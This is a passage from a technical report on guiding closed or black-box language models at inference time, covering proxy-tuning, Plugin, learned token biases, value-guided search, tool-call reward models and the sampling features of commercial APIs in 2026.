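In their main test, Liu and colleagues used the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and its chat version to guide the larger Llama 2 base models. On average, this closed 91% of the gap between the base model and Meta's own chat version at 13 billion parameters, and 88% at 70 billion. The gain varied by task. On grade-school math problems, the guided 70-billion-parameter model rose from 9.6% to 32.0%, about halfway to the chat version's 51.8%. On a test of truthfulness, it scored 92.3%, higher than the chat version's 85.8%.

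Proxy-tuning can also teach a format. When the researchers fine-tuned the small model on math solutions that give the final answer after four hash signs, more than 99.7% of the guided models' answers did the same. The method requires probabilities for the whole vocabulary. If an interface returns only the top five tokens and the hash signs are not among them, the developer has no probability to raise.

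The results are less encouraging for code, which tool calls resemble. A 7-billion-parameter code model on its own solved 68.9% of the problems in one benchmark within ten attempts. With that model guiding them, Llama 2 13B solved 65.7% and Llama 2 70B solved 70.7%. On a second benchmark, the small model alone beat both guided models. The hotel should therefore check whether its small tuned model can write the calls without the closed model.

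*CPT* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2024) points out that proxy-tuning trains the small model alone but then combines its logits with those of two other models. CPT includes the other models' logits during training as well, so that the small model learns to make the combined prediction correct. Across six language tasks, a 7B model guiding Llama 2 13B this way reached an average accuracy of 73.0%, compared with 70.6% for ordinary proxy-tuning. The tuned 7B model also scored 70.6% by itself, so ordinary proxy-tuning gained nothing on average from the larger model. Fine-tuning the 13B model directly with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, gave 76.5%.

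### Proxy-tuning GPT-3.5

Liu and colleagues also tested their method on a model that was actually closed. They used a version of GPT-3.5 whose training data reportedly ended in September 2021, and asked it multiple-choice questions about news from June 2022 to December 2023. To make the tuned copy, they trained Llama 2 7B further on articles they found by searching for each question. The interface returned only the five most likely tokens, so they reweighted just the letters A to D and took the highest-scoring one. They dropped the 1.8% of questions for which none of the four letters appeared.

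GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 54.2% to 56.5%, or about 80 more correct answers among roughly 3,500 questions, which is too large a difference to be chance. The tuned Llama model supplied useful information even though it scored only 37.2% by itself. But the training articles were chosen for the test questions, which makes the task easier than keeping a model up to date in general. The researchers don't report what happens if GPT-3.5 gets the articles in its prompt instead.

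They limited the test to single letters because the interface always started a new turn in the conversation instead of continuing a partial answer. They write that this ruled out any task that needed more than one token. Han and colleagues nevertheless guided GPT-3.5 through whole home-search programs in the same year, without explaining how.

### The need for a shared vocabulary

Proxy-tuning adds logits token by token, so all the models must have the same vocabulary. If the closed model has a single token for `400` but the small model writes it as `4`, `0` and `0`, the small model has no logit to add to the closed model's logit for `400`. The GPT-3.5 test avoided this problem because it needed only four letters, which are single tokens in both vocabularies. Liu and colleagues note that tokenisers are often public even for closed models such as GPT-4, so a developer could look for a small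 model with a matching vocabulary or train one.

*Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) describes the general solution of converting the models' predictions to a common unit such as bytes (a byte is usually one character in English text). In *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time*, Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2025) do this by finding every valid token sequence that covers the text so far, grouping the sequences by the byte that comes next, and adding the probabilities in each group. In their comparison, an earlier method from *Exact Byte-Level Probabilities from Tokenized Language Models for FIM-Tasks and Model Ensembles* (2024) took 2.7 times as long.

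The conversion made proxy-tuning work across model families. Hayase and colleagues guided Llama 3.1 8B with two versions of OLMo2-1B, which has a different tokeniser. This raised Llama's accuracy on grade-school math from 55.3% to 76.6%, although the tuned OLMo model scored only 51.9% on its own. On an instruction-following test, the guided model only matched the tuned OLMo model.

This doesn't help much with a closed model, because the developer needs even more access. The sums require probabilities for the whole vocabulary. The models also have to generate one byte at a time, while an English token averages about 4.5 characters.

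The same research shows that sending a closed model a partial answer as text can distort its predictions if the text ends in the middle of a token. After "Hello", OLMo2-1B gives " world" a probability of about 3%. After "Hello wor", it gives "ld" only about 0.05%. Its tokeniser always turns " world" into one token, so the word was never split there in training. A developer who cuts off a function name in the middle could get similarly distorted probabilities for the rest. It is safer to end the text at a token boundary of the closed model's own tokeniser.

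### The Plugin model

Hiranandani and colleagues use one small model instead of two. Their method, Plugin, multiplies the probabilities directly:

guided probability of y = b(y) · r(y) / (sum of b · r over all tokens)

Here b is the closed model's next-token distribution and r is the small model's. During training, the developer runs both models on a correct example from the task, multiplies their probabilities, and adjusts only the small model to make the correct next token more likely under the product.

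Joint training matters because multiplying two independently trained models counts their shared preferences twice. If a small model assigned the same probabilities as the base model (67%, 24% and 9%), the product would raise "double" to 87%, even though the small model added no new information. In joint training, the small model learns what the closed model lacks. Its ideal output is proportional to the target probability divided by b, the same kind of ratio that proxy-tuning estimates with two models.

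The researchers derive the method from work on mislabelled training data. Suppose a classifier learned from labels that were sometimes wrong. If T(i, j) is the probability that an example of class i carries the label j, then

noisy probability of j = sum over i of T(i, j) · clean probability of i

Hiranandani and colleagues treat each next token as a label. The task examples have clean labels, and the closed model has learned from a noisy version of them, in which other tokens sometimes replace the ones the developer wants. Anyone who knows T, the matrix of probabilities that one token replaces another, can correct for these errors.

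With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the matrix T would have 10 billion entries, which would vary with the context. The researchers therefore keep only the diagonal, which has one factor per token, and use the small model to predict these factors from the context.

Making T diagonal doesn't fit the theory. Each row of T must sum to 1, so a diagonal T must be the identity matrix, which means that no label is ever wrong. The researchers say that a diagonal matrix represents errors spread equally over all other tokens, but such errors would put nonzero entries off the diagonal. The product formula is still sound without the label-noise argument, because with suitable factors it can turn b into any distribution over the tokens to which b gives nonzero probability.

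In the tests with Llama 3.1 8B as the base, the small model had a single transformer layer. The table shows BLEU scores, which measure overlap with a reference text on a scale from 0 to 1. "Small model alone" is a model of the same design trained on the same examples.

| Task | No examples | Three examples in prompt | Small model alone | Plugin | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant descriptions | 0.323 | 0.353 | 0.245 | 0.369 | 0.370 |
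| Sentences from facts | 0.145 | 0.203 | 0.128 | 0.254 | 0.264 |
| Sentences from given words | 0.064 | 0.064 | 0.075 | 0.267 | 0.274 |
| Adidas product descriptions | 0.012 | 0.018 | 0.051 | 0.061 | 0.072 |

Plugin beat prompting on every task and came close to LoRA, which needs access to the model's weights. The benefit of combining models is clearest on the third task, because neither model did well alone. On the Adidas task, Plugin's lead over the small model is within the variation between runs. Three people who compared 100 Adidas descriptions with the originals judged Plugin's version closer than the three-example prompt's about 81% of the time.

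Hiranandani and colleagues tested the method on open models, Llama 3.1 8B and two sizes of GPT-2, and treated them as closed by working as if they didn't have the weights. The tasks were all text generation, with no tool calls. BLEU would also be a poor measure for tool calls because it scores overlap with a reference text, and a booking with one wrong date overlaps almost completely with the correct one. The researchers expect the method to struggle with tasks that require complex reasoning.

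### One fixed bias for every position

Cohen and colleagues learn one number δ for each token in the vocabulary and add it to that token's logit at every step, whatever the prompt, so they need no second model.

To learn the numbers, they sample answers from the base model, score them, pick random positions in each answer and calculate

Ẑ(y) = average over positions of [1 if the token there is y, otherwise 0] · exp(β · r) / π0(y | prefix)

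Dividing by π0 corrects for how often the model chooses each token. A token with a probability of 25% appears in a quarter of the samples, so each appearance counts four times. Ẑ(y) therefore estimates the average exponentiated reward from inserting y at a random position and letting the base model finish. The bias for y is the logarithm of the sum of Ẑ(y) and a small constant, shifted so that the biases average zero. The constant keeps rare tokens, for which there is little data, from getting extreme biases.

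A fixed bias equals the ideal correction, log Z, only if the advantage of any token over any other is the same in every context. Cohen and colleagues also prove a guarantee for cases where this is only approximately true:

gain in reward ≥ V · (1 − exp(−β)) − ε · √(T/8)

This version applies to rewards between 0 and 1. V is the average variance of the reward for a given prompt, T is the length of the output, and ε is the largest distance between the fixed bias and the ideal correction, measured over the whole vocabulary. If the base model succeeds 30% of the time on every prompt, V is 0.21. With that V, a 1,024-token answer and strong guidance, improvement is guaranteed only if ε is below about 0.02, which is very strict. A fixed bias may still help when the guarantee doesn't apply.

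On 5,000 MATH problems, the learned bias raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 30.3% to 33.1%. Fine-tuning with LoRA and reinforcement learning did better, as expected, because it can respond to context. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the bias raised accuracy from 22.2% to 28.9%, and LoRA reached 31.1%. That test had only 45 questions, so these scores represent 10, 13 and 14 correct answers.

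The bias seems to improve how the model presents and ends its answers more than its mathematics. It makes the end-of-text marker more likely, along with the word "Problem", at which the test software stops reading. It makes words such as "Question", "Explanation" and "Lesson", which often begin unwanted extra text, less likely. Unguided Llama 3.1 8B scored only 33.9% on GSM8K here but 82.9% in Zhou and colleagues' tests, which also suggests formatting problems. A better prompt might therefore have helped more than the bias did.

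Cohen and colleagues also learned biases that reward short answers, choosing settings that kept accuracy close to the base model's. Llama's average answer fell from 941 to 864 tokens and Gemma 2 9B's from 316 to 299, while Qwen3-4B's hardly changed. LoRA cut Llama's average to 466 tokens.

### What a fixed bias could do for tool calls

Nobody appears to have tested a learned bias on tools, but some of its effects are predictable from its form. It should work well on errors that are the same in every call. If the hotel's model wrongly calls `reserve_room`, for example, a negative bias on the token that begins `reserve` and a positive one on `create` would help. A bias against words like "Sure" could also stop the model from introducing a call with an explanation. The hotel should switch these biases off when the model replies to guests, because the model may need to say that it has reserved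 a room.

A fixed bias can't represent a rule such as "set the location before the price", because it favours `location` just as much after the location is set. Suppose a home-search program has four lines that begin with `set_`. On the first, the model correctly writes `location` 35% of the time. On each of the other three, it wrongly repeats `location` 2% of the time, and a repeat makes the program fail. If the model makes no other mistakes, the program succeeds 33% of the time.

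| Bias on `location` | Correct on first line | Wrong repeat on each later line | Whole program correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35% | 2% | 33% |
| 1.6 | 73% | 9% | 54% |
| 3 | 92% | 29% | 33% |

A moderate bias helps a lot because the base model already tends not to repeat the location. A stronger bias overrides that tendency, and the gain disappears. A guide that uses the context could raise the probability of `location` only on the first line, which would bring the success rate close to 94%.

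A fixed bias works less well for arguments that depend on the user. A bias of 2 towards "twin" helps guests who want twin beds, but if the model gives "twin" a 7% chance when a guest asks for a double, the same bias raises that chance to 36%.

### Choosing by the available data

The methods differ in what they learn from as well as in how they use the context. Value-guided sampling is included for comparison.

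| Method | Factor for each token | Learns from | Needs a shared vocabulary | Responds to context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy-tuning | Tuned copy's probability / untuned copy's | Usually demonstrations | Yes | Yes |
| Plugin | Small model's probability | Demonstrations | Yes | Yes |
| Learned bias | exp(δ) | Reward | No second model | No |
| Value-guided sampling | exp(β · V) | Reward | No, if the guide reads text | Yes |

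A demonstration is a correct output for the model to imitate. A hotel that only knows which bookings went through has rewards instead, but it can use the successful calls as demonstrations.

If the hotel trained Plugin on the closed model's own successful calls, the ideal factor for each token would be proportional to the chance that the call succeeds after that token. Plugin would then learn the same quantity as a value model with a pass-or-fail reward, but less efficiently, because its training data would leave out the failed calls. If the closed model succeeds 20% of the time, that means discarding four out of five attempts.

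Plugin is also harder to use when an interface returns only a few log-probabilities, because it needs the closed model's full distribution at every position of the training text and during generation. Ordinary proxy-tuning doesn't use the closed model in training, so a developer can prepare both copies of the small model in advance and then reweight whichever top tokens the interface returns.

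## Choosing among whole calls or steps when no probabilities are returned

If an interface returns only text, the developer can't look up the model's probability for each token, but can estimate probabilities by sampling repeatedly. If the hotel's model has a 24% chance of generating a call for twin beds, about 24 of every 100 sampled calls will be for twin beds.

To reweight by reward, the developer draws N outputs, gives each a weight of exp(β · r), and picks one at random in proportion to the weights. The weights don't include the base model's probabilities because those already determine how often each output is drawn. As N grows, the distribution of the chosen output approaches p*, the reward-reweighted distribution. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) calls this method soft best-of-n. With a very large β, it becomes ordinary best-of-N, which always picks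 the highest-scoring output.

Sampling often misses rare options. Eight samples include an option with a 3% chance only 22% of the time. A guide that uses log-probabilities can promote a token with that same chance, as long as the interface lists it.

### How many samples it takes

If one sample succeeds with probability p, at least one of N independent samples succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N. GPT-3.5 has a 17.4% success rate for home search without an example, so eight independent samples would include a correct program about 78% of the time, and a perfect judge would then pick it.

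In *Know What You Don't Know*, Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) solve the formula for the number of samples. To reach a target success rate C, the developer needs log(1 − C) / log(1 − p) samples, rounded up. For a 95% target, that is 16 samples when p is 17.4% and 149 when p is 2%.

These figures are lower when some requests are harder than others. Suppose the model succeeds 30% of the time on half of the requests and 4.8% of the time on the rest. The average is still 17.4%, but eight samples include at least one success only 63% of the time.

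Choosing among smaller pieces can save a lot of samples. For example, if a model gets each line of a six-line home-search program right 74.7% of the time, it gets the whole program right 17.4% of the time. If the developer samples four complete programs, at least one is correct 53% of the time. If the developer instead samples each line four times and keeps a correct version before moving to the next line, the program succeeds 98% of the time. Both methods generate 24 lines, but the second needs at least six requests and a judge that can recognize a correct line.

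Beam search generalizes this by keeping several partial outputs. The developer extends each of K partial outputs in M different ways, scores all K · M results and keeps the best K. An extension can be a sentence, an argument, a call or an agent's whole action. Whole actions are the easiest to use because they don't require prefill or a pasted partial answer, and the application already sends a new request after each tool result.

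### BBox-Adapter

Sun and colleagues' BBox-Adapter guides GPT-3.5 one sentence at a time with a scoring model of 0.1 to 0.3 billion parameters. The target distribution, which they call an energy-based model, is p* with a learned score, g(x, y), in place of β · r. They have no reward function, so they train the scoring model to tell good answers from GPT-3.5's own.

The training uses a ranking loss. The adapter scores a group of answers, of which one is good and the others come from the model, and the loss is

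−log( exp(g of the good answer) / sum of exp(g) over the group )

The loss falls as the good answer's score rises above the others. At the optimum, the score g equals, up to an added constant, the logarithm of the ratio of an answer's frequency among good answers to its frequency among the model's answers. The adapter learns this ratio from samples, without needing either probability. Sun and colleagues also penalize large scores to keep training stable.

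The adapter then trains in rounds. In each round, the current adapter guides GPT-3.5 through the training questions. The researchers select the best answer to each question as the new positive example, using the known solution, GPT-4's judgement or both, and the remaining answers become negatives. Early negatives are easy to spot, while later ones are mistakes that the current adapter still lets through.

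The adapter may learn to recognize the style of the good answers instead of their quality. Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, guard against this in a similar method by counting the model's own correct answers as positives and adding corrupted expert answers to the negatives. Sun and colleagues also count the model's own correct answers as positives.

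To answer a question, BBox-Adapter runs a beam search that keeps three partial answers by default. In one example, one plane makes 44 trips and a second makes twice as many. A quarter of the second plane's trips are split equally between France and Germany, and the question asks how many go to France. GPT-3.5 alone worked out that the second plane makes 88 trips but answered that one goes to France. The search kept the sentences that continued the calculation from 88 and reached the right answer, 11.

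| Test | GPT-3.5 | With adapter | Fine-tuned by the provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA (yes-or-no reasoning) | 66.6% | 72.3% | 76.9% |
| GSM8K (grade-school math) | 67.5% | 74.3% | 69.9% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 77.0% | 83.6% | 95.0% |
| ScienceQA (school science) | 72.9% | 79.4% | 79.0% |

The adapter column gives results for the better of two adapter sizes, trained with both known solutions and GPT-4's judgements. With GPT-4's judgements alone, the gains were 3.3 to 6.0 points, so a developer without an answer key could still benefit. But the unguided model gave only one answer per question. A majority vote over several answers, which needs no adapter, would have been a fairer comparison.

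On StrategyQA and GSM8K, training the adapter cost $3.48 and $11.58, compared with $153 and $216.50 for fine-tuning through Microsoft's Azure service. Answering a thousand questions cost $5.37 and $12.46 with the adapter, $7.50 and $28.30 with the fine-tuned model, and $0.41 and $1.22 with plain GPT-3.5. The adapter is therefore cheap to train, but each answer costs 10 to 13 times as much as with plain GPT-3.5. A simpler version, which samples complete answers and lets the adapter choose one, cost $2.20 and $3.10 per thousand questions and achieved more than half of the gain.

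An adapter trained on GPT-3.5's answers also helped two other models on StrategyQA and TruthfulQA, but on GSM8K it added less than 0.2 points to either model's score. The results are good evidence that a small model can steer a closed one through text alone. But none of these tasks involved tools, so they don't show whether the method can get the arguments of a call right.

### Splitting one call into decisions

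In *ToolPRM*, Lin and colleagues divide a tool call into the function name, the argument names and the argument values. For the hotel booking, the search would first choose `create_booking`, then `bed_type`, then `"twin"`, and so on. A process reward model, which scores the steps of an answer as well as the result, checks the partial call along the way. The model has 3 billion parameters. It predicts "+" or "−", and the score is the probability of "+" relative to "−".

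To make the labels, Lin and colleagues had two open models write calls for requests with known answers. They labelled each function name and each argument (its name and value together) as correct if it exactly matched an accepted answer. They also labelled the complete set of arguments, the complete call and the complete response. The training set has 5.1 million labelled steps, about 86% of them positive.

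These labels record whether the call is correct so far, so the score does not estimate expected success, as a value would. Two correct openings get the same label even if the base model usually makes a mistake when continuing one of them. The search can compensate by catching the later mistake, as long as some of the sampled continuations are correct.

Lin and colleagues recommend that developers "explore more but retain less" by sampling many continuations but keeping few partial calls. They argue that keeping a call with a wrong function name or value wastes computation because the error can't be repaired later. In their tests, keeping more partial calls sometimes lowered accuracy even though total computation increased. Waste alone can't explain that drop, and a more likely reason is that each extra wrong call gives the scorer another chance to rate one too highly.

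The table compares search methods on three sizes of Hammer2.1, an open model fine-tuned for function calls. The Berkeley scores are averages over four kinds of single-turn task, and the ToolAlpaca scores are average F1 for functions and arguments.

| Method | Berkeley 1.5B | Berkeley 3B | Berkeley 7B | ToolAlpaca 1.5B | ToolAlpaca 3B | ToolAlpaca 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided | 82.8 | 86.9 | 88.7 | 69.3 | 71.6 | 72.8 |
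| Token-level beam search | 79.6 | 82.5 | 85.5 | 64.9 | 68.8 | 71.0 |
| Majority voting | 83.4 | 86.1 | 88.3 | 68.3 | 67.1 | 72.2 |
| Best-of-N | 83.9 | 86.0 | 87.4 | 69.5 | 68.7 | 73.3 |
| ToolPRM | 85.6 | 88.9 | 89.5 | 72.9 | 72.0 | 73.4 |

ToolPRM scored highest in every column, though by very little on ToolAlpaca with the 7B model. The gains were largest for the 1.5B model, which is half the size of its scorer. Token-level beam search, which looks for the text with the highest total probability, lowered every score. Best-of-N did worse than the unguided model in three of the six columns, although its judge classified 98.4% of calls correctly on held-out data. Lin and colleagues suggest that random sampling introduces small errors that ruin whole calls.

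None of the guided models was closed. Unguided GPT-4o scored 87.7 on the Berkeley tasks and 77.7 on ToolAlpaca. The guided 7B model scored higher than GPT-4o on one benchmark and lower on the other.

### Scoring an agent's next action

*Enhancing Decision-Making for LLM Agents via Step-Level Q-Value Models* (Zhai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested a step-level value model with closed models. The agents shop on a simulated website (WebShop) or answer questions by searching Wikipedia (HotPotQA). At each step, the agent proposes five actions, such as a search or a click, and the value model, which has 1.3 billion parameters, chooses which one to carry out.

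The training data came from running Monte Carlo tree search with Phi-3-mini, a small open model. The search tries several actions at each step, continues each one to the end of the task, and uses the average of the results to value the earlier steps. Zhai and colleagues then paired each action on the best path with the lowest-valued alternative at the same point, and trained the value model to prefer the better one. On HotPotQA, fewer than 400 pairs from about 250 questions were enough for a clear improvement.

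| Agent | WebShop, alone | WebShop, guided | HotPotQA, alone | HotPotQA, guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini (open) | 0.30 | 0.61 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (open) | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4o-mini (closed) | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| GPT-4-turbo (closed) | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.44 | 0.50 |

The scores are average rewards over 100 test tasks. GPT-4o-mini's gains are substantial, while GPT-4-turbo's are small enough to be due to chance. On WebShop, the four guided agents scored within 0.04 of one another, so most of the difference between strong and weak models disappeared once the value model made the choices.

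For Phi-3-mini, Zhai and colleagues also tried sampling five whole attempts and keeping the one with the highest true reward from the site. This scored 0.50 on WebShop, below the 0.61 from choosing each action with a value model, even though the value model had no access to the true reward. As in the six-line program, it helps to correct a mistake before the next step builds on it. Choosing each action requires generating roughly five times as many tokens.

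A general-purpose language model can also review actions without being trained to do so. In *Reinforced Agent* (Ta, Zhu and Shayandeh, 2026), GPT-4o proposed tool calls on τ²-bench and a second copy checked them before execution. GPT-4o alone passed 48.7% of tasks. When the reviewer chose among five candidates per step, the pass rate ranged from 47.3% to 53.8%, depending on its instructions and whether it graded each candidate. The pass rate was highest, at 55.8%, when the reviewer wrote feedback for GPT-4o to act on.

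Feedback changes the model's input, so it can lead to a call that GPT-4o would hardly ever sample without it. But all the improvement came from the telecom tasks, where the pass rate rose from 41.2% to 64.0%. Airline and retail results fell slightly.

A reviewer can also break correct calls. On the Berkeley leaderboard, Ta and colleagues report that their best reviewer corrected 36.8% of GPT-4o's errors and broke 11.7% of its correct answers. These figures can't apply to the whole test. GPT-4o was right about 91% of the time on requests that needed a tool, so such a reviewer would fix about 3 answers in 100 and break more than 10, yet measured accuracy rose to 91.8%. At 91% accuracy, a reviewer that fixes 36.8% of errors improves results only if it breaks less than 3.7% of correct answers.

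### Reward models for finished calls

The easiest scorer to add to a closed model is one that reads a complete call. In *ToolRM*, Agarwal, Abdelaziz and colleagues (2025) trained such scorers with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters on 180,000 examples, each pairing a correct call with an incorrect one that an open model had actually written. The loss rewards scoring the correct call higher, so the scores rank candidates for the same request but don't estimate the probability that a call will succeed.

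They also built a test of 1,500 such pairs. The most common errors were wrong argument values (650 cases) and wrong function names (403). Reward models trained on human preferences for ordinary text often missed these errors. Large language models used as judges picked the correct call more than 80% of the time, but their size makes them expensive to run.

Qwen3-0.6B's average score across five benchmarks rose from 39.5% to 64.4% when the 14B reward model chose among 32 calls, slightly above the unguided Qwen3-32B's 63.8%. All the guided models were open, and the larger ones gained little.

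Conversations with several turns were harder. The table shows multi-turn accuracy on the Berkeley leaderboard, with 32 samples for each judge.

| Model | Unguided | 7B judge | 14B judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 26.4% | 30.5% | 31.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 38.3% | 35.3% | 39.6% |
| xLAM-2-8B | 67.0% | 61.3% | 61.6% |
| xLAM-2-32B | 65.3% | 63.5% | 63.3% |

Both xLAM models, which Salesforce trained for function calling, got worse with either judge, although the same judges improved their single-turn scores. When an agent is already good, the judge has fewer errors to fix and more chances to wrongly reject a correct call.

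Another project with the same name, *ToolRM* (2025), argues that the wrong calls in Agarwal and colleagues' test are too easy for strong judges to spot. Its own multi-turn test includes mistakes by stronger models, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two newer benchmarks test judges on single steps of an agent's work. In *AgentProcessBench* (2026), some of the 20 language models tested leaned towards calling steps correct, and combining step scores with outcome scores improved best-of-N. In *ToolPRMBench* (2026), larger and more capable models made better judges, and reinforcement learning seemed to help judges handle unfamiliar cases.

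### When more samples make the result worse

With an imperfect judge, drawing more samples also raises the chance of getting a wrong call with a high score. Suppose 17.4% of the hotel's sampled calls are correct and the judge scores them 0.9. It scores most wrong calls 0.1, but 1% of all samples are wrong calls that it scores 1.0. This judge is right about 99% of samples, yet best-of-N picks a correct call only if the N samples include at least one correct call and no wrong call scored 1.0. The success rate is 0.99^N − 0.816^N.

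| Samples | Success with a perfect judge | Success with this judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 17% |
| 8 | 78% | 73% |
| 16 | 95% | 81% |
| 64 | almost 100% | 53% |
| 128 | almost 100% | 28% |

With more than about 174 samples, the hotel would do better to take a single call without judging it. The average score keeps rising as the number of samples grows, so the hotel can't detect the problem from the scores.

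Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove that best-of-N can deteriorate in this way once N passes a threshold. They measure the judge's quality by ε², its mean squared error on the base model's outputs, which is about 0.02 in the hotel example. They also show that an imperfect judge limits every method of selection. In the worst case, the result falls short of the best achievable reward by at least

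¼ · √(C · ε²)

where C measures how rarely the base model writes the good outputs. For pass-or-fail tasks, if the goal is to match the model's own successful outputs, C is 1/p. A model that succeeds 2% of the time has a C of 50, so with the same ε² the shortfall can be 25 percentage points. The bound covers only cases where C is at least 16, or p at most about 6%. An unfamiliar tool can easily fall in that range, which makes the judge's accuracy especially important there.

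Their experiments on GSM8K show the same pattern. With several base models and a publicly available reward model, accuracy first rose with N and then fell, while the reward model's scores kept rising. Huang and colleagues propose an alternative that accepts or rejects samples at random, with a penalty for moving far from the base model. They prove that its performance doesn't deteriorate as N grows.

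A moderate β provides similar protection in the hotel example. If the hotel uses soft best-of-n with β = 5, the deceptive calls gain little over the correct ones because they score only 0.1 higher. As the number of samples grows, the success rate approaches 85% instead of falling to zero. At β = 50, it would approach only about 10%.

In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) question this theory's use of average reward. They study the win rate, meaning how often one answer beats another in a direct comparison, because developers usually train and test reward models on such comparisons. Best-of-N is still open to reward hacking when judged by win rate, but a simple variant provably avoids it. The win rate may well be the better measure for chat answers, but Huang and colleagues' average reward fits tool calls more closely, because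 a hotel cares how many bookings succeed.

An overconfident judge can also lead the developer to draw too few samples. Park and colleagues found that process reward models for math often overestimate the chance of success, especially with weak models and hard problems. If a judge estimates a 50% chance when the true chance is 17.4%, a developer aiming for a 95% success rate would draw five samples and succeed at most 62% of the time. Park and colleagues retrain the judge to also predict a cautious lower estimate, which they use to set the number of samples.

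### Actions with real effects

Sampling eight booking calls as text changes nothing in the hotel's system. Best-of-N over an agent's complete attempts can have real effects, because the agent must act during each attempt to see what happens next. Zhai and colleagues could run five attempts per task because WebShop is a simulation, but on a real shopping site the agent might have placed five orders.

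Tree search has the same problem because it must return to an earlier state after trying an action. Zhai and colleagues avoid the problem during use by running tree searches beforehand and training the value model on them. The hotel could do the same with a test copy of its booking software.

Going back to an earlier step may not help much. *Choosing Before Acting* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that 95% of failed agent runs remained unrecoverable after going back one step, and 76% after going back four. Some of these tasks may have been too hard for the agent from the start, so the figures don't prove that an early mistake caused the failure. In 49% of the choices where logs allowed a comparison between tools, the agent preferred a tool with a lower success rate than an alternative, so its own ranking was a poor guide to what to do next.

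Li and colleagues train a model to predict the success of a tool call before the agent makes it, without running real tools for every alternative. Some comparisons come from logs of similar situations in which agents chose different tools, and others come from a language model that simulates the outcome of each choice.

A third set comes from a simulator that gives each tool, and each transition between tools, a random reliability based on the logs. It multiplies these numbers along a path to estimate the chance of success. The simulator takes little compute, but it represents only which tool follows which, so a booking for the wrong date gets the same estimate as one for the right date. The method also uses the predictions to train the agent's weights. A developer can't do this with a closed model, but choosing among proposed calls doesn't require it.

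A company without a test copy can still treat actions differently according to their effects. The hotel's agent can safely check room availability for several dates, because a search changes nothing. It might place a temporary hold on a room if the software can release the hold without a fee. A refund or a confirmation email is much harder to take back, so the value model or an employee has to approve it first.

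## What commercial interfaces allow in 2026

Han and colleagues could guide GPT-3.5 in 2024 because OpenAI's interface returned the five most likely tokens at each position. Nobody can repeat the experiment on the same model now, because OpenAI scheduled the last versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo to shut down by 23 October 2026. OpenAI's newest models return no log-probabilities, and recent Claude models from Anthropic reject other settings that developers could use to guide sampling.

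### Current access

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, for demanding professional work, and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November 2026 (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*). According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2*, developers who switch to either model must remove log-probabilities, temperature and a related sampling setting from their requests. Both are reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, and developers can turn the reasoning down to "low" but not off.

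Some slightly older models are more flexible. GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Terra can run without reasoning, according to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*. OpenAI tells developers to remove log-probabilities and sampling settings from requests to this family when reasoning is on, which implies that both work when reasoning is off.

Developers should test whether a model returns log probabilities for alternative tokens before relying on them, because support has varied by model and over time. In the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, users tested models with reasoning off. GPT-5.1 returned five alternative tokens per position, but GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 returned a server error when asked for more than one. Later, GPT-5.4 accepted a request for 20, while GPT-5.4 mini still failed.

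The table shows the position in November 2026. Anthropic has traditionally offered neither log-probabilities nor token bias, and its *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) mention neither in the entries for the models it launched between September and November. OpenAI has two main interfaces, Chat Completions and the newer Responses, and GPT-6.2 can call tools only through Responses.

| Feature | GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | GPT-6 Sol and Luna, reasoning off | Recent Claude models |
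|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probabilities | No | Up to 20 per position, for message text only | None announced |
| Token bias | Listed for Chat Completions, but tool calls need Responses | −100 to 100 | None announced |
| Temperature and similar settings | No | Yes | Haiku 5.5 can reject them |
| Prefill | No option described | No option described | Haiku 5.5 can reject it |
| Forced tool choice | Not among the settings OpenAI lists as unsupported | Yes | Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 reject it |

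The middle column relies partly on a general reference page, where OpenAI warns that support differs between models. Anthropic's older models accept more options than its new ones. Code that used prefill or set a temperature on Claude Haiku 4.5 can fail on Haiku 5.5. In August, Anthropic removed the sampling settings from the main methods of its Python library.

Developers who run an open-weight model on their own or rented machines have none of these restrictions because they control the sampling software. If another company hosts the model, that company decides what its interface returns.

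### What each loss does to guidance

Without log-probabilities, a value model has no list of candidates to score and no base probabilities to multiply. The developer could estimate these probabilities by sampling the next token 100 times, but a token with a 1% chance would be missing from 37% of such batches. This method also assumes that the model starts its answer immediately, whereas a reasoning model generates its reasoning first.

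Even an interface that returns log-probabilities may not return them for tool calls. OpenAI documents them only for the text of a message or a refusal, and a native tool call is in a separate part of the response. To guide a tool call, the hotel would have to ask the model to write the call as an ordinary message, then parse it with its own program. OpenAI can still enforce a JSON format on the message, so the hotel would still get well-formed calls.

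Without prefill, a reasoning model given the unfinished call in its prompt may reconsider the whole request and write a different call from the beginning.

Losing control of temperature also affects selection among whole calls. If eight sampled calls are all the same, best-of-N does no better than a single sample, and the developer can't raise the temperature to get more variety. Rewording the prompt for each sample might help, but then the samples no longer come from one distribution, so the reweighting formula doesn't strictly apply.

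Forced tool choice is a limited kind of prefill. It requires the model to call a particular function, so the hotel could force a call to `create_booking` and sample only the arguments. On the Claude models that reject this setting, the hotel can offer a single tool and ask for it in the prompt, but the model may still reply in ordinary text.

### Hidden reasoning

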